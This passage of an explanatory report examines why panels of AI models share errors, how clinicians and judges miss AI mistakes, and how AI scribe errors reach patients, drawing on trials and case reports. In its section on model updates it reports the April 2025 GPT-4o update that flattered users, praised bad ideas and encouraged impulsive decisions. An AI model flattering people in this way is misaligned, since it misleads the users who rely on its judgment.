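The variance formula also shows how much a panel of models is worth as a check. Dividing the number of models by the bracket gives the number of independent checkers that would do as well:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of nine models from seven families overlap. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to checking a line in a medical note against the transcript. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6 independent models.

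When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Having the models reason step by step before answering raised the correlation. Models from the same family were only slightly more alike than models from different families, so agreement between the AI reviewers in the scribe audit is also limited evidence.

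An answer counts as wrong here if it disagrees with most of 100 human annotators. Many of the items are ambiguous, but that isn't the main reason the models fail together, because the panel was worth only 2.7 independent models even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. People also share misconceptions, but fewer than the models do. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

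Voting was also disappointing in the Colombian test. The majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. If 15 models with the same average accuracy had made their errors independently, their majority vote would have been right on about 98%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a user has no way of knowing which one to believe.

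Using a different kind of checker may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised grading models and found that their errors were correlated too, including when the researchers switched to each vendor's more expensive version. Another option is to look for contradictions, for example by asking a model about a statement and then about its negation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this method misses false beliefs that the models share and apply consistently, because they produce no contradictions.

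The limit has a simple mathematical form. Dividing the variance of the number of failures by n² gives the variance of the share of sites that fail:

p(1 − p)[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero, but ρ doesn't change. If failures are independent, going from 100 sites to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation of the share from 1.4% to 0.14%. If ρ = 0.5, the same increase cuts it only from 10% to 9.9%.

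Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a limit to how much averaging over different models reduces the variance in AI trading agents' decisions. They gave seven language models 64 invented market situations and removed the part of each decision that the gap between a share's price and its true value could explain. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over more models could not bring it below 0.010. The correlation between models was higher when they were more capable, and having the same developer made no significant difference.

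The researchers then let AI agents trade in a simulated market. When the agents had accurate information, their similarity helped, and prices followed true value more closely as more of them took part. In another run, every agent received the same false commentary, which understated the share's true value by 25% to 30%. When AI agents made up the whole market, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

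The study is about finance, and Ross and colleagues leave open whether other fields behave the same way. Hospitals and courts have no market price that makes everyone's decisions more alike. The finding most likely to carry over is that shared models do well when the shared information is good and badly when it is false, such as an invented precedent in a database that many legal tools search.

### One update changes every site

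Copies of a model also change together. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI acknowledged that the update also fed people's anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, by OpenAI's own count.

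An update like this changes p in the formula at every site within a short time. If the error rate at the 100 hospitals rose from 2% to 6%, the average number of failures would rise from 2 to 6, even though no hospital had changed anything. Doctors also pick up bad habits, but thousands of them don't pick up the same habit in the same week.

A correction to a shared model also spreads as fast as an error. OpenAI needed days to undo the change that made its chatbot flatter users, whereas retraining the staff of 100 hospitals would take months. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about discrimination, which may be easier to detect and remove when all the decisions come from one algorithm. Shared models are therefore most dangerous while a fault goes unnoticed, and a flattering chatbot is much easier to notice than an AI scribe that has started to omit one allergy in fifty from patients'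 notes.

An update can make a model more accurate overall while helping some people less than others. Amazon's software for judging the tone of a text became more accurate between 2020 and 2021, but the improvement was mostly on cases that competing products already got right, according to Stanford HAI. It improved less on the cases that every product got wrong.

A hospital can avoid a sudden change by insisting on a fixed, dated version of the model and testing the next version before switching. This works only if the vendor discloses which model the scribe runs on and the hospital can detect when the model has changed. The hospital also needs to know which model each scribe uses because two scribes with different brand names may run on the same model, in which case checking one scribe against the other adds very little.

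## Why a human check misses errors

Hospitals and courts usually leave the final check to a person. A second model would often miss the same errors as the first. The person has to notice that something may be wrong, find the source, compare it with the output and overrule the model. An error gets through if any of these steps fails. If the steps were independent and a doctor managed each one nine times out of ten, the doctor would catch about 66% of the errors (0.9⁴).

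### From noticing to overruling

Errors are hard to notice because a false sentence reads just like a true one. In one of the telephone consultations that Fox and colleagues used to test AI scribes, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still included a physical examination describing the rash. A doctor who reads the note straight after the call would probably spot the error, but one who signs it in the evening, after thirty other patients, is likely to miss it.

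A reviewer can miss an omission because nothing on the page marks it. The same is true when a model gives advice. Cotterill, a trainee clinical scientist in Britain's National Health Service, points out that if a model lays out the options and leaves out a good one, a senior doctor will have to think of it independently to consider it.

Checking a draft against its source takes time. Clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, according to *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare. At that pace, forty notes take three hours. A lawyer has to look up every cited case and read enough of it to see whether it supports the argument.

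A doctor reviewing a note has to compare it with the consultation in two ways. The doctor can catch fabrications by checking each sentence of the note against the consultation, and omissions by looking in the note for each important fact from the consultation and deciding which absences matter. Someone who reads only the note and asks whether each line sounds right hasn't really done either check.

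People checking a machine's output may accept an error even when they know the right answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or the evidence should overrule it. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and attributed this bias to how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). If they are right, knowledge alone offers limited protection, because an expert with too much to do can't pay attention to everything either.

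### Doctors who received wrong advice

The clearest evidence comes from trials in which researchers insert errors on purpose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the recommendations on three cases contained deliberate errors.

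Graders who didn't know each doctor's group gave the doctors with flawed advice an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors with flawed advice made the right first-choice diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the others. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

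These scores average over all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the three with flawed advice was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

Adding an explanation to the AI's advice may not solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

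Time pressure can make a reviewer's errors worse without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed their answer to follow the AI 67 times, and 38 of these changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Changes from right to wrong stayed at about 7% of assessments under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were less accurate. The sample was too small for more than descriptive statistics. The experts also had the tissue in front of them, whereas a busy doctor checking a note can skip looking for the source.

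### How many errors reviewers catch

For drafts, the most useful figure is the share of errors that reviewers remove. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary-care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some with planted errors. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to Fox and colleagues. *For the record* reports a much better result for notes produced by speech recognition, where human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

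| Reviewers | What they had to find | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Primary-care doctors | Errors planted in AI-drafted messages | about 25–33% |
| Clinicians with the source beside them | Omissions | 50.4% |
| Twelve radiologists | Missing words that the rest of the text gives away | 61.8% on average, from 42% to 92% |
| Reviewers of speech-recognition notes | Clinically significant errors | about 88% |

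Some of the variation in detection rates probably reflects how visible the errors were. Speech recognition often inserts a word that makes no sense in its sentence, which is easier to notice than a language model's error in a sentence that reads normally. If reviewers caught 30% of the 500,000 faulty notes instead of the 80% assumed in the earlier illustration, 350,000 would go uncorrected, up from 100,000.

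The doctors in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This is surprising, because *For the record* warns that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify. One possible reason is that doctors know what a short reply to a patient should contain, so they notice a missing instruction, but have a less clear idea of what to expect in a long consultation note.

Doctors do correct AI drafts in ordinary work. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* counted 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements in 200 notes, or about nine edits per note. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 41% of the 141 who used AI scribes said they corrected nearly all of their notes, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. These figures don't give a detection rate, because they leave out the errors doctors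 didn't notice.

### Judges, lawyers and content reviewers

Outside medicine, there is little evidence on how often human checks miss AI errors. There seems to be no published trial of how many planted fabrications lawyers or judges catch. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reports more than 1,500 court cases involving AI hallucinations, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from that number without knowing how many filings lawyers checked successfully. Williams also finds that New York's court rules leave judges to improvise tests of AI tools.

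*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), the largest experiment with judges, measured productivity. It randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant called JudgeGPT with training specific to the tool, the same assistant with general training, or general training alone. At the median level of exposure, giving judges the assistant with specific training corresponded to 6.3% more resolved cases per district, and appeals fell slightly. The fall in appeals is mildly reassuring about quality, but an appeal can expose a fabricated legal authority only if somebody notices it.

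Some judges see risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on these judges, finds no sign of over-reliance. In the first randomised field trial, judges followed the score's recommendation 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. In another study, the scores' influence declined over time. But a risk score gives one recommendation on a question the judge already has to consider, whereas a drafted order may contain dozens of statements that the judge would otherwise never have thought about.

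The best available experiment on content moderation used members of the public. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) showed 450 people in Germany a feed of twelve posts, two of them illegal, and asked them to report the illegal ones under the right legal provision. A third of the participants had no AI help. The rest had help from an AI that was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

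When the AI recommended a single, wrong provision, 46% of participants still chose the right one. The figure was 74% when the AI listed arguments for and against several provisions, even though it made the strongest case for the same wrong one. Errors close to the right answer reduced accuracy the most. When the AI was right, participants given a single recommendation answered correctly slightly more often (86.7% against 82.0%, a difference that could be due to chance), and their median decision time was 204 seconds instead of 236.

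The better design therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. If we take the averages at face value, listing arguments gains 28 points when the advice is wrong and loses 4.7 when it is right, so it is better overall only if the AI errs in more than about 14% of cases. These figures may not apply to professional moderators, who know the rules better but have far less time per post.

### Why rare errors slip through

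A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in note after note has good reason to look less closely. Suppose an odd phrase is ten times as likely in a faulty note as in a sound one. If 10% of notes are faulty, a note with the phrase has a 53% chance of being faulty. If only 1% are faulty, the chance falls to 9%, so a doctor who ignores the phrase will usually be right and will learn to keep ignoring it.

Each error also takes longer to find as errors become rarer. At 4.5 minutes a note, even a perfect reviewer spends 45 minutes to find each faulty note when 10% are faulty, and seven and a half hours when 1% are.

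A drop in the share of errors that doctors catch can cancel much of the benefit of a better model. If 1,000 of 10,000 notes contain errors and doctors catch 90% of the faulty notes, they miss 100. If a new model cuts the number of faulty notes to 100 but doctors catch only 50% of them, they miss 50. The error rate has fallen by a factor of ten, from 10% to 1%, but the number of missed faulty notes has only halved. A hospital that assumed its doctors were still catching 90% would expect them to miss only 10.

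A smaller improvement could even lead doctors to miss more errors. If the error rate fell from 10% to 5% and detection dropped to 50%, doctors would miss 250 faulty notes instead of 100. But at an error rate of 1%, they would miss no more than 100 even if they caught none.

These detection rates are invented, and the size of the real effect for AI drafts is unknown. Three of the six cases in the Pakistani trial contained deliberate errors, a far higher rate than a doctor would see with a good tool, so doctors could miss a larger share of errors in practice than they did in the trial.

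In one trial, few of an AI model's errors clearly misled the pathologists using it, even though errors were rare. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read samples with and without a specialised AI model, whose displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Accuracy was lower with the AI in 32 observations (0.6%), and in 12 of those the reader had clearly adopted a wrong prediction. The 0.6% is low partly because the AI was seldom wrong, but clearly adopting only 12 of 120 wrong predictions is still a good result. Pathologists have to examine the sample anyway, so checking the AI takes little extra work, whereas a doctor who checks a scribe's note against a recording has to do a separate task.

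### Links, warnings and a recorded first answer

Links to sources make checking easier, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI answer with its sources. They judged whether the sources supported the AI answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

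In 48 decisions, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder. But the doctors had opened and rated the sources, which most people don't do, and were still misled when they compared them with the AI's answer.

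The doctors also rejected good advice. In 171 decisions they were wrong at first and the AI was right, but in 61 of these they still didn't reach the right answer. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, more often than the doctors were with its help. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious of the AI could therefore make the results worse.

All of these doctors had recorded a judgment before seeing the output. They still gave up right answers, and without a comparison group, nobody can say whether recording a judgment first made this less frequent. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first and as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, according to *AI Consilium*, but this result does not settle whether recording an answer first helps doctors catch errors.

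A recorded answer at least makes disagreement visible, so a third person can decide. In the dermatology study, that would have meant referring at least 219 of the 736 decisions, about 30%. The method hardly works for an AI scribe, because the doctor would have to write the note first.

Warnings on doubtful outputs have better support. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. The doctors assessed six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

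The lights were based on the average rating of three language models from different families. Such a panel may well spot an error that a researcher inserted, but a green light on an error that all three models share could make a doctor less careful than no light at all.

### Second readers, training and planted errors

If two people each catch half of the errors, and do so independently, they catch 75% together. A second reader who knows that a colleague has already approved the note, and only skims it, may catch almost none of the errors the first reader missed.

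AI second readers are cheap but poor at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues gave AI reviewers pairs of notes that differed by one error. The reviewers scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered text, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would get 50%. The researchers suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to look up.

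Performance improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. On real notes from commercial scribes, it flagged 85.1% of those with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of those in which the earlier audit had confirmed no error. Some of these alarms were probably justified, but a doctor who gets warnings on nearly half of all apparently sound notes will soon stop reading the warnings. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 5.2%, but it also reduced detection to 32.2%.

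The evidence that training helps is mixed. Every doctor in the 2025 Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. Untrained doctors might have done worse, but the trial didn't include any. Pakistani judges who were trained specifically to use JudgeGPT asked it fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are hard to verify, and gave it more text to improve. This reduces the number of difficult checks, even if judges don't get better at them.

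Planted test errors would address the problem of errors being rare, but nobody seems to have tested them as a remedy for AI drafts in a randomised trial. A hospital could insert known errors into some drafts, tell doctors it does this, and remove any that remain before the notes enter the record. If 1% of drafts were faulty and the hospital planted errors in another 4%, doctors would meet errors five times as often. The hospital could also estimate its detection rate, though only roughly at first. If doctors caught 25 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 64%. The planted errors would have to resemble the scribe's real ones, including omissions, or doctors would only get better at finding the planted kind.

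## How errors in notes and medical advice reach patients

An error that a doctor misses in a draft becomes part of the medical record, where other staff will treat it as fact. Suppose a patient tells her family doctor that penicillin once made her face swell, but the AI scribe writes "no known drug allergies". MDedge quotes Wael Salloum, a cofounder of the clinical AI company Mendel, as saying he had seen AI summaries with this phrase for patients who did have drug allergies. This is only a vendor's anecdote, but the error is plausible because the phrase is true of most patients and therefore very common in medical text.

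### From the note to the prescription

The family doctor has the best chance of catching the error because she heard what the patient said. But doctors missed many of the planted errors in the trials, and this error looks like a routine phrase.

The error may next enter the coded part of the record, which includes the problem list (the patient's diagnoses) and the allergy list. Prescribing software generally checks these lists, not the text of the notes. Some scribes can fill in parts of the record themselves, according to *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England. Otherwise a member of staff updates the lists and can ask the patient again. An older entry that mentions penicillin should also prompt someone to ask, but a patient new to the practice may not have one.

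AI scribes also draft referral letters. The specialist who receives the letter wasn't at the original appointment, so the patient is the only independent source. Many specialists ask about allergies, but the question is easier to skip when the letter already contains an answer.

At the hospital, a doctor may copy the phrase into an admission note, or a summarising tool may repeat it. Copying was routine long before generative AI. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) examined about 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system and found that half of the words duplicated earlier text about the same patient. They did not measure how many of the copied statements were wrong. Copying also makes an error look better supported than it is. The statement that the patient has no allergies now appears in the note, the letter and the summary, and a reader may take these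 for three confirmations although they all come from one sentence.

Finally, a hospital doctor prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The software finds nothing on the allergy list and gives no warning. A pharmacist or nurse can still ask the patient before the first dose. The patient may also object if she is awake and knows that amoxicillin is a penicillin.

Five checks would let through only about 3% of errors (0.5⁵) if each independently caught half of the errors that reached it. But a check that compares a document with a copy of it can't catch errors that appear in both. If only the first doctor and the last nurse check against what the patient says, and the other three checks compare copies, 25% of errors get through (0.5²).

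An invented allergy, such as the aspirin allergy that Fox and colleagues found in a test note, can spread in the same way. It may be even harder to discover, because doctors avoid the drug and never see that the patient tolerates it. She may receive a less effective treatment for years as a result.

### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) documents a case that involved several of these steps. A healthy man in his mid-20s was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he didn't have. His record contained a summary by Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima Health that condenses incoming documents and suggests codes for them. He had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis at about that time, but the summary left this out and instead described chest pain, probable angina, type 2 diabetes and a list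 of drugs with doses. It gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City, which looks like placeholder text from a sample document.

The employee who reviewed the summary corrected the mistake but then lost concentration and saved the original version, according to Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS). The false entry presumably led to the screening invitation, which the man thought was an administrative error. The next day, at a blood test he had already booked, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through the record with him.

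Noble called this a one-off human error. A person did make the wrong click, but it did damage only because the draft was false. An NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. An error that someone notices but saves anyway counts as missed in the detection rate d.

An entry for diabetes and angina also looks doubtful in the record of a healthy man of that age. It could have stayed much longer in the record of a 70-year-old with several illnesses.

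### Errors that patients and doctors noticed

Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, looked into AI scribes after people told its local branches about errors in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), draws on 44 personal stories it collected and a poll of 4,039 adults it commissioned.

*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) described several of the watchdog's cases at the end of August. In one, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the protective coating of the nerves. The scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient heard that they had demyelination, which underlies multiple sclerosis. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking the antidepressant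 Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. One summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

Patients often noticed the errors themselves. One, a healthcare professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and described the episode as "very traumatising" even though the service eventually corrected the error. Another, who has a communication disability, read AI-generated notes that didn't match what they had meant to say. A patient who can't follow medical language or never looks at the record would probably have missed both errors.

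These stories can't show how often errors occur, because people chose whether to send them in. Not all are negative, and one patient found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians who write their own notes.

The poll suggests that patients are a weaker safeguard than these cases imply. Nearly 90% of the 2,795 respondents who had an appointment in the past year weren't aware of a scribe, though many of those appointments probably didn't involve one. A patient who doesn't know a scribe was used has less reason to check the note, and would probably blame the doctor for any error. According to Stanciuc, 27 scribes are in use in England, so complaints are also spread across many products.

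Doctors have noticed similar errors. AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’* covers a webinar held by Avant, an Australian organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes. Participants described a scribe that invented an entire neurological examination and another that recorded a contraceptive pill for a male patient. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, heart specialists report that their scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care". It also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had mentioned a history of cancer. Any doctor would notice the first error, but the next doctor to read the notes might assume that the cardiologist had a reason for the chemotherapy advice. The same clinic cut documentation time by about 30% per visit and reported better eye contact with patients.

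### Errors in hospital summaries

Hospitals also use generative models to summarise existing records for the next doctor, and these summaries can repeat old errors and add new ones. In August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted a preprint about one such tool, Epic IP Insights, which works inside the record software of a seven-hospital health system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the main results. An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 statements, about 60 per summary, and flagged 11.79% of the statements as hallucinations, which is the 12% in the headline. That is an average of about seven per summary, and if they were spread at random, almost every summary would contain at least one.

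The detector also makes mistakes. Doctors checked its verdicts on 295 statements and agreed with 96.95%, disagreeing on nine. If the detector made errors at the same rate in the other summaries, the true hallucination rate would be between about 8.7%, if all nine errors were false alarms, and about 14.8%, if all nine were missed hallucinations. The uncertainty is larger than this range suggests because the 295 statements came from only five summaries. The rate also counts an invented date the same as an invented diagnosis.

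Omissions may be a bigger problem for the patient with the penicillin allergy. On average, the tool used only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Hospital records are repetitive, so a good summary doesn't need every note, but it can't include an allergy that appears only in the notes the tool skipped. When the tool summarised the same case twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs, so two doctors treating one patient could read different histories. Even so, 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed were comfortable relying on the summaries with little verification.

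Comparisons with doctors are less discouraging. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior doctors assessed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them. They found no difference in overall quality and preferred neither. The model's summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies, but the doctors' were just as likely to contain fabrications, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*. Some of the doctors' apparent fabrications may have been true, since a doctor can know things that nobody wrote down. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers rated the AI's one-sentence introductions to emergency patients as more accurate and complete than the doctors'.

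In practice, a doctor edits the draft before it takes effect. NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, tried AI summaries on 100 admissions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that junior doctors changed less of the AI drafts than of those written by physicians, but senior doctors then flagged more inaccuracies in the AI ones. Such drafts may therefore save time partly because errors go unfixed. Editing can also offset much of the benefit. In a pilot described in *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, errors needed correction in 40% of cases, and the tool didn't clearly reduce clinicians' mental workload.

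In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, 11 hospital doctors received draft discharge summaries by email every morning and could use or ignore them, according to Stanford (2026). They mostly reported missing information (25%) and factual mistakes (20%), and rarely reported made-up content (2%), according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. Many of the omissions were events that happened after the overnight draft, or laboratory results stored outside the notes. A better model wouldn't fix these omissions, because it wouldn't have the information either. The time savings were small and could be due to chance, but the doctors' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4.

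### A randomised trial of two scribes

Patients' stories and pilot studies can't separate the effect of an AI scribe from other differences between doctors. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use another scribe called Nabla, or write notes as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024.

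UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time doctors spent writing a note fell by 41 seconds with the AI scribe Nabla, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, and by 18 seconds in the control group. The researchers estimated Nabla's advantage over the control group at 9.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX, the other scribe tested, had no clear effect on time. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the time saved per scribed note could be larger than these averages. Burnout scores improved by about 7% with either scribe compared with the control group, but the researchers want larger trials to confirm this.

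The doctors reported seeing clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" on average (2.7 out of 5 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla). Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common. These ratings cover only errors the doctors noticed, and there is no equivalent rating for the control group's notes.

The trial recorded one mild adverse event, and doctors used a scribe in roughly 15,000 visits. If the event happened in one of those visits, and if doctors noticed every such event, the result is statistically compatible with anything from about 20 to 3,700 events per 10 million notes. That range includes the invented central figure of 1,000 harmed patients used earlier, but also much lower and much higher ones. The trial was large enough to measure seconds per note but much too small to measure injuries.

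Other studies found modest time savings. Consultant360 describes a 24-week randomised trial with 66 practitioners, in which AI scribes saved about 22 minutes of documentation a day without lowering the quality of notes. Mass General Brigham reports that across five American hospitals, documentation time fell by 16 minutes a day and doctors saw one more patient every two weeks. If doctors spend the saved time checking notes or listening to patients, scribes could prevent some errors as well as cause others. These results don't show how doctors spent it.

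### Chatbots that advise the public

Wrong advice can harm a patient without entering a medical record. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain gets an answer that no doctor has reviewed, and has to decide what to mention and which suggestion to follow.

In a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help people assess an illness. Participants read a description of an illness, named a possible condition and decided how urgently to seek care. Some used a language model, and the others used any source they liked. When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in less than 44.2%.

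The models recognised most of the illnesses, but this didn't help people who left out important symptoms or couldn't tell which suggestion was right. People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, who used their own choice of sources. They were worse at naming a relevant condition, and the control group's odds of doing so were about 1.76 times as high. The participants weren't ill themselves, and the models, which included GPT-4o, are now old. A newer one might ask better follow-up questions.

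In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji comments on this research and advises patients not to use public language models for diagnosis or triage for now. He points out that clinicians learn to diagnose from the unstructured, incomplete information that most patients provide.

Chatbots can also build on a mistake in the question. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, put a single invented medical term into prompts and found that popular models such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1 would elaborate on it (MedCity News, *Popular AI Chatbots Are Spreading False Medical Info, Mount Sinai Researchers Say*, 2025). A patient who looks up a garbled drug name from an AI-written note could get a convincing description of a drug that doesn't exist.

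More specialised systems still produce some potentially harmful advice in tests. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* describes an AI agent that combined laboratory results with data from wearable devices to write health summaries for 30 people. Clinical experts judged the potential harm to be none or minimal for 83% of the summaries, mild for 15% and moderate to severe for 2%. If a million users each received one summary, 2% would be 20,000 summaries, though these ratings, like those of scribe errors, describe potential harm and not injuries.

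### An assistant for clinicians in Kenya

With an assistant that warns clinicians about their own mistakes, the clinician decides first and the model checks. The best evidence on such tools comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, treat most of the patients there. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background while the clinician fills in the record. It shows green when it finds no problem, yellow for a warning the clinician can open or ignore, and red for a warning the clinician must read before continuing.

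*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits with AI had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% without it, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with 57%. When errors are this common, even an imperfect tool can prevent many of them. In a clinic where mistakes are rare, the same tool's false alarms might outweigh its benefits.

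Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. The reviewers saw only the written records, so if the tool mainly prompted clinicians to write things down, better notes could have looked like better care. Two doctors reviewing the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of the patient outcome data was missing.

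The tool helped only when clinicians acted on it. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a problem the tool rated red. After Penda made the software more reliable and promoted it to staff, the share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group, where clinicians couldn't see the alerts. Clinicians with the tool also learned from it. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

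*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of how an almost identical version of the tool affected patients' health. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers estimated the true effect at between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

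Expert reviewers again rated the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly. Most patients in primary care recover even if the clinician makes a mistake, so fewer errors may change outcomes only slightly, and a trial of this size could easily fail to detect the change. The 13% drop in treatment errors is therefore not a reliable estimate of injuries avoided. In the formula for harm, the reduction in e may be real while the harmful share h is very small.

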